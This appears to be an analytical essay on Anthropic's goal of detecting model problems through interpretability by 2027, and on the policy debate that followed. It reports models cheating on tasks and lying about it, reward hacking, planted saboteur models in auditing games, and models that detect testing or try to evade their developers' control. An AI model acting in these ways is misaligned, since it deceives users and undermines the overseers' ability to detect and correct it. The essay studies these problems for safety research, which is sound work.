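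Some researchers defend the premise that a network's reasoning takes a form people can grasp, which Hendrycks and Hiscott called a mere assumption. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They call this a hypothesis, and say that one can define precisely how well an explanation fits a model. Such a measure would give the two sides something to test, but it doesn't show that anyone can extract enough explanations from a large model in time to be useful. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, made a more practical defence. It pointed out that OpenAI's tests had given OpenAI little insight into what the flattering ChatGPT update was changing inside the model, which is a good reason to want better tools.

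### Whether the essay addressed the right problem

Within days of the essay, people who follow AI safety were discussing it on an online forum. Some doubted Amodei's claim that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world scenarios. The person who opened the discussion thought it was plainly out of date. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 were already known for cheating on tasks and lying to users about it, apparently knowingly, and in his view Microsoft's Bing chatbot had earlier been obviously power-seeking.

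Amodei had anticipated some of this in a footnote. He accepted that models sometimes cheated in real use, but said they lacked a general intention to lie in order to gain power. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about how bad the behaviour had to be before it counted. The objection still weakens one of his arguments. If users could already see models lying, developers didn't need interpretability to establish that models lie, only to find the cases users could not see.

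David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, criticised the essay for treating interpretability as a way to solve "prosaic alignment", which means aligning AI systems built with roughly today's methods. He said this would clearly not scale to the systems that companies were planning to build. When someone asked why, he answered that companies intended to build agents under pressure to optimise, and that the known failures of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, would apply to these agents even if they were built on language models. The questioner thought it was foolish for every leading company to bet on prosaic alignment, but wasn't convinced that the bet would clearly fail.

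Findings from 2026 support Manheim's worry about reward. Both OpenAI and Anthropic found that training had rewarded their models for exploiting loopholes. This shows that such training produces faults, but the experiment with probes and models rewarded for cheating had mixed results on whether interpretability can detect them. A commenter on Nanda's post feared that if interpretability worked extremely well while the rest of alignment remained unsolved, people might trust a system that was still dangerously misaligned.

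Manheim also complained that Amodei's essay welcomed interpretability as a short-term capabilities advantage while presenting it as safety work, as if the two didn't conflict when companies are racing each other. The longest argument in the discussion was about Amodei's claim that nobody could stop AI. One participant called the claim propaganda because it was so convenient for Anthropic and Amodei had offered so little argument for it. Another replied that Amodei might simply believe it, as many people do. Amodei has since moved somewhat towards these critics by calling for a slower pace, although he still rejects a pause.

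The 2027 goal hardly came up. People who doubted that Anthropic should be building its AI models at all had little reason to discuss when it would be able to reliably detect problems in them.

### Views from inside Anthropic

Anthropic's researchers have said little in public about the goal. Neither Chris Olah nor Evan Hubinger, who works on testing Anthropic's alignment methods, appears to have commented on the date. Olah's remark about "dark matter" in neural networks suggests caution, but it was about the whole field. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes his general thinking when he led a team at OpenAI, years before Anthropic set the goal. Josh Batson's prediction about how much people would understand in another year or two was closest to the goal in timing, but it didn't address detecting problems.

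Anthropic has long described interpretability as one bet among several. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* lists interpretability with better supervision of models and other research directions as part of a "multi-faceted" approach. Sam Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers*, written for Anthropic's alignment blog at about the time of Amodei's essay, applies the same idea to systems with roughly the abilities of human experts. It doesn't mention the goal, but it is the fullest statement by a staff member that bears on it.

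Bowman thought that if an early, very capable system was misaligned enough to do irreparable harm, some known technique would probably reveal it in time. He didn't think any single technique was robust enough to rely on, but he estimated that about half a dozen, each developed with serious effort, should be enough, because a model would have to hide its intentions from all of them at once. He thought a thorough understanding of alignment could easily take many years. He expected the first very capable systems to arrive before then, so developers would have to rely on trial and error.

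Bowman's view is close to Nanda's, although he was more confident that layered methods would work. It also supports a different goal from Amodei's, in which a company's methods, including interpretability, together detect the dangerous problems. Bowman limited his optimism to systems that are not much better than people at reasoning. He wrote that a model beyond that point might find ways past the tests that no human tester had thought of.

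Part of Bowman's evidence was that researchers had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing before release could not have caught. Anthropic's 2026 incidents make this claim harder to defend, because the company's audits had not shown how severe the misalignment was. He could reply that those audits weren't thorough enough, since a simulated version of the test later easily provoked severe misbehaviour. He has also continued to test the idea, and worked on the study in which an investigator identified all three planted saboteurs.

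Jack Lindsey, whose team ran the experiment on Sonnet 4.5, disagrees with Nanda's team at Google DeepMind mainly about how to work. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help while he is looking for it. His team starts with an odd behaviour or an interesting question and tries everything until they understand it. Nanda's team thought this had been unusually successful, but that Lindsey's group was better placed than most to work that way. Lindsey and Batson also worked with Nanda on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review to which Smith and colleagues referred readers for more flaws in sparse autoencoders, so the two companies did not disagree about the weaknesses of Anthropic's best-known method.

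Like Nanda, one of the people behind Anthropic's auditing game became less optimistic about interpretability. He wrote on social media that simple methods had done well on several tasks where interpretability had seemed to excel. In the auditing game, for example, plain searches of the training data had worked well. He concluded that the successes of sparse autoencoders were less impressive than they had looked, and that interpretability was a less important line of research because it could beat the alternatives on fewer tasks than he had thought. Amodei had presented the same game as a sign that interpretability was becoming useful.

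## What Amodei asked of other companies and governments

Amodei thought Anthropic was more likely to reach the 2027 goal if the whole scientific community worked on interpretability, so after stating the goal he made requests of competitors, academics and governments. He called the measures he proposed for governments "good ideas in their own right", worth adopting even if interpretability research produced no results.

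### More resources from Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Amodei acknowledged that Google DeepMind and OpenAI already did some interpretability research and strongly encouraged them to give it more resources. He also offered a commercial incentive, saying that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a unique advantage, especially in industries that value an explanation for each decision, and that competitors who disliked that idea should invest more too.

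A company that expects an advantage from its interpretability methods has a reason to keep the best ones to itself, which fits awkwardly with the request for a shared effort. The incentive also doesn't quite match the 2027 goal. A lender that pays for interpretability wants to know why the model turned down a loan, and a developer could get very good at answering that without getting any better at finding deception.

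Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since given sparse autoencoders a lower priority and turned to more practical problems, but this is weak evidence of how much the company spends. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. According to a summary of that report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, more than four times its February valuation. The two sides didn't agree on a sale because Goodfire's management thought the company might be worth more in the long run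 if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

The account relies on unnamed sources and describes an offer rather than actual spending. Still, it suggests that OpenAI wanted to add interpretability expertise quickly. The breaches seem to have prompted this, rather than fear of losing customers to Anthropic.

In November the companies settled for a partnership. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse its models' internal computations during training, looking for known risks and for odd behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for their findings is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish them.

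This is close to what Amodei asked for. But Goodfire's job includes debugging, so OpenAI will presumably keep changing its training in response to what Goodfire finds, which Amodei had warned against. OpenAI would need a different check at the end, and it's unclear whether the company plans one that looks at a model's internals.

### Start-ups and academics

Amodei also mentioned that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups. That same month, it had joined Goodfire's $50 million funding round, led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* quotes him calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Goodfire planned to use the money for research and for Ember, a platform that gives customers direct access to a model's internal workings.

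Anthropic put in $1 million, or 2 percent of the round. This was its first direct investment in another start-up, so the gesture probably mattered more than the amount. PR Newswire's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* announced a round three times as large in February 2026. Nobody can tell how much Anthropic's backing contributed to that, but investors are clearly now willing to fund interpretability. Goodfire's decision to stay independent suits Amodei's aim of spreading the work across the field, since an acquisition would have given one developer its staff and tools.

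Amodei urged academics to work on interpretability, writing that it has "the flavor of basic science" and that researchers can study many parts of it without huge amounts of computing power. He particularly wanted neuroscientists to join, because they can collect data from an artificial network much more easily than from a brain and can apply some of the conclusions to brains.

In a footnote, Amodei complained that mechanistic interpretability sometimes met "substantial cultural resistance in academia". He cited a report that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had rejected a very popular workshop on the subject for reasons that looked like pretexts. If that was true, he wrote, it was self-defeating at a time when academics were looking for ways to stay relevant. One rejected workshop is weak evidence about academia as a whole, and Amodei was relying on other people's reports of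 it.

Access is probably a bigger obstacle than attitudes. University researchers can examine small open models as closely as they like, but the 2027 goal is presumably about models like Claude and GPT, whose activations they can't read unless the developer lets them. Amodei did not offer them this access in his appeal. Under its November programme, OpenAI provides model checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different stages of training, but only to Goodfire and three other organisations it selected.

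### Transparency instead of a mandatory scan

Amodei asked governments not to require an "AI MRI", at least not yet, because the practice was so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He wanted "light-touch" rules that would make companies disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. Anthropic had already suggested this approach to a California task force on advanced AI models.

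Amodei explained his reasoning more fully in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that when Anthropic tried giving itself fixed lists of safety requirements for future models, requirements that mattered very little tended to take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turned out not to be on the list. Laws are harder to change than a company's own list. A scan mandated in 2025 could well have had the same problem, since companies would have had to run and document whatever sparse autoencoder analysis the law described, shortly before researchers moved on to other methods.

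The weakness of disclosure is that a company decides what to disclose. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's law and also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that a company will, if necessary, submit one version for the law and have another "for real". He also doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. But he thinks the reports published so far by Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google have often been alarming and embarrassing for the companies, which suggests they were not mere publicity.

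Legislators did much of what Amodei asked. In June 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed this in the New York Times and called for a federal transparency standard instead (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). He said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already disclosed such information voluntarily, but that their incentives might change as models became more powerful. California passed its transparency law, SB 53, later that year with Anthropic's support. New York's RAISE Act followed, then Illinois's SB 315 in early 2026.

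These laws are about safety practices in general, so they promote interpretability only if companies already use it or want to be seen using it. Anthropic was already describing its interpretability experiments in system cards.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a government programme on interpretability and on ways to control AI systems and protect them from attack. This went further than Amodei's essay, which didn't ask governments to fund interpretability. The recommendation itself provides no funding, so its value depends on the money that follows.

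### Export controls as a security buffer

Amodei's second request to governments was to enforce limits on selling advanced chips to China. He had long supported these controls because he wanted democracies to stay ahead in AI, and in the essay he argued that they could also allow more time for interpretability. If controls gave democratic countries a lead of one or two years, those countries could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems, and still build them first. Without controls, he expected the US and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, which would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

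This only works if the lead exists. In November 2026 Amodei said it was rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Even 12 months would only just reach the low end of the range he had hoped for. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September that China had continuously narrowed the gap despite the restrictions. Chinese companies could rent the best American chips remotely from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American officials and developers accused them of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

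Amodei could reply that he had promised a long lead only from "effective and well-enforced" controls, and that the actual controls were neither. The US still restricted the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them, but Donald Trump was open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip. Beijing avoided buying it, to develop its own industry. Trump's administration had also held back from tougher action against chip smuggling and from sanctioning companies that copied American models. Washington had reason to be careful, because China supplies the rare earths used in missiles and drones, and in 2025 it guaranteed their flow in exchange for lower tariffs. In his June essay Amodei credited the controls with a major part of the American lead and asked Congress to tighten them through two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH. By November he had added a third, on chip security.

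The size of the lead also depends on how it is measured. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, they need American models to copy, so a slower American frontier would slow them down too. Mowshowitz thinks the US has more room to slow down than Amodei allows, since catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, and how a small advantage in models would lead to military dominance when manufacturing, energy and minerals matter as well. These objections make the lead harder to measure, but they don't show that it is useless for gaining time.

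A more serious problem is that no company can use the whole lead over China on its own. Suppose the leading American developer is nine months ahead of China and three months ahead of its closest American rival. It can delay for three months alone, but if it waits longer, the rival overtakes it and the delay achieves little. To use the other six months, the American companies have to wait together. In September, Amodei acknowledged that some helpful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

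According to Alberto, Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's 2025 argument assumed that a government with a lead would feel secure enough to slow down, but the American government wanted to extend its lead.

Even if everyone agreed to wait, interpretability would have to share the extra time with the other safety work that Amodei listed in September. Waiting also doesn't make anyone work on safety. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose a more direct approach. Governments would specify when automated AI research becomes too dangerous, and would give companies that passed that point incentives to move resources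 from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. Fist, Khan and colleagues also want to extend the lead over China to gain time for managing risks, much as Amodei did, but they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks.

Amodei's argument was therefore reasonable about what a lead would be worth but too optimistic about the conditions for using one.

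### From disclosure to binding rules

By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he wrote that he had favoured transparency in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how to test for them. He thought Claude Mythos Preview had since proved that AI models were strategically important tools, so he wanted governments to regulate them roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

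Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or deter the release of a model that failed. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarizes the detailed framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay. The rules would cover only developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect.

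The proposal is much stricter than the one from 2025, but it still doesn't require an "AI MRI". Testers would have to find out whether a model might escape its developers' control, and could choose how to do it. This avoids Amodei's old objection that it was unclear what a law should require, and it could do more for interpretability than requiring it directly. If behavioural tests can't settle whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, a tester with the power to block a release has good reason to ask for evidence from the model's activations. That would only help if the testers had access to the activations and the skills to use them.

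In November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess risks before training or internally deploying an advanced model, not just before releasing it. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei also wanted the government to stop companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability levels "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he thought a federal law should be a minimum, with states free to go further.

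The waiting period is the most useful of these ideas for interpretability. Anthropic had warned in its safety roadmap that interpretability work on a new model might take longer than the time available before release, and a wait of two or three months would allow more time for it. Anthropic has introduced an experimental 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier. This is about a sixth to a quarter of the proposed period and leaves very little time to investigate a new model's internals.

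The critics disagreed about whether the proposals were too weak to work or the wrong kind of measure. Mowshowitz supported most of the proposals but pointed out that the major companies already test their models and use outside testers, so a legal duty to test achieves little unless failing has consequences. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wanted to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, even if detection of model problems improved, and said that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to do it.

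In September Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the more limited programme that OpenAI announced in November. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

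One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to undermine its developers. Mowshowitz quotes the terms for publishing the results in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't demand a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. These are decent terms, even if the access falls short of what Altman promised. Outsiders would need similar terms to check a claim that Anthropic had met the 2027 goal, since much of the evidence would also be confidential.

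### The training delay

Along with his proposals, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead, so Anthropic was using a noticeable part of the buffer Amodei had described in 2025. Lotz reports that the main purposes were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the quality of its alignment, so interpretability was not the main use of the time. Interpretability may benefit indirectly if researchers use it to check the alignment work.

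The delay is also relevant to the claim that a company can't afford to hold back. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company was listed on the stock market. One day's trading can have many causes, but investors evidently weren't alarmed.

### Pachocki's proposal

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published eight days before Amodei's November essay, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki asked developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until their ability to "understand and monitor AI behavior" reached a concrete milestone. Amodei had described a race between interpretability and the power of AI models, and a rule like this would delay more powerful models to give interpretability time to catch up.

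The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers give the model *N* words or word fragments that it didn't see in training, and take the average of

$$-\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. The average is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A value of 0.99, which OpenAI reported for GPT-3.5 on its own internal code, means that the model was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options (assuming natural logarithms, which are usual). Pachocki wrote that skills in hacking and mathematics emerged below 0.8, or about 2.2 options. He expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, which is about two options, but didn't know what they would be.

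Pachocki thought AI could produce many rapid improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring probably wouldn't keep up. He also expected models to become more aware of being tested and the main methods of auditing them to become less effective. Amodei had made much the same case in 2025, but Pachocki added that developers should make a binding commitment to wait.

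Perplexity has weaknesses as the basis for a limit, and Pachocki listed several. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, such as the ability to reason step by step. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki suggested combining perplexity with other measurements, which would help if they covered the later stages of training.

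PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers also objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and that Pachocki set no first limit or date. Altman endorsed the proposal, but it would work only if competitors accepted the same restrictions.

The milestone is even less well defined than the limit. Pachocki's one example was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He didn't specify the successor, though a tool that reads activations is an obvious candidate. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he also didn't say how the milestone would be measured or who would verify it. Anthropic's 2027 goal could serve as such a milestone, but only if the company first specified which problems a method has to find, what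 share of them it has to find, how many false alarms it may raise, and who outside Anthropic would check.
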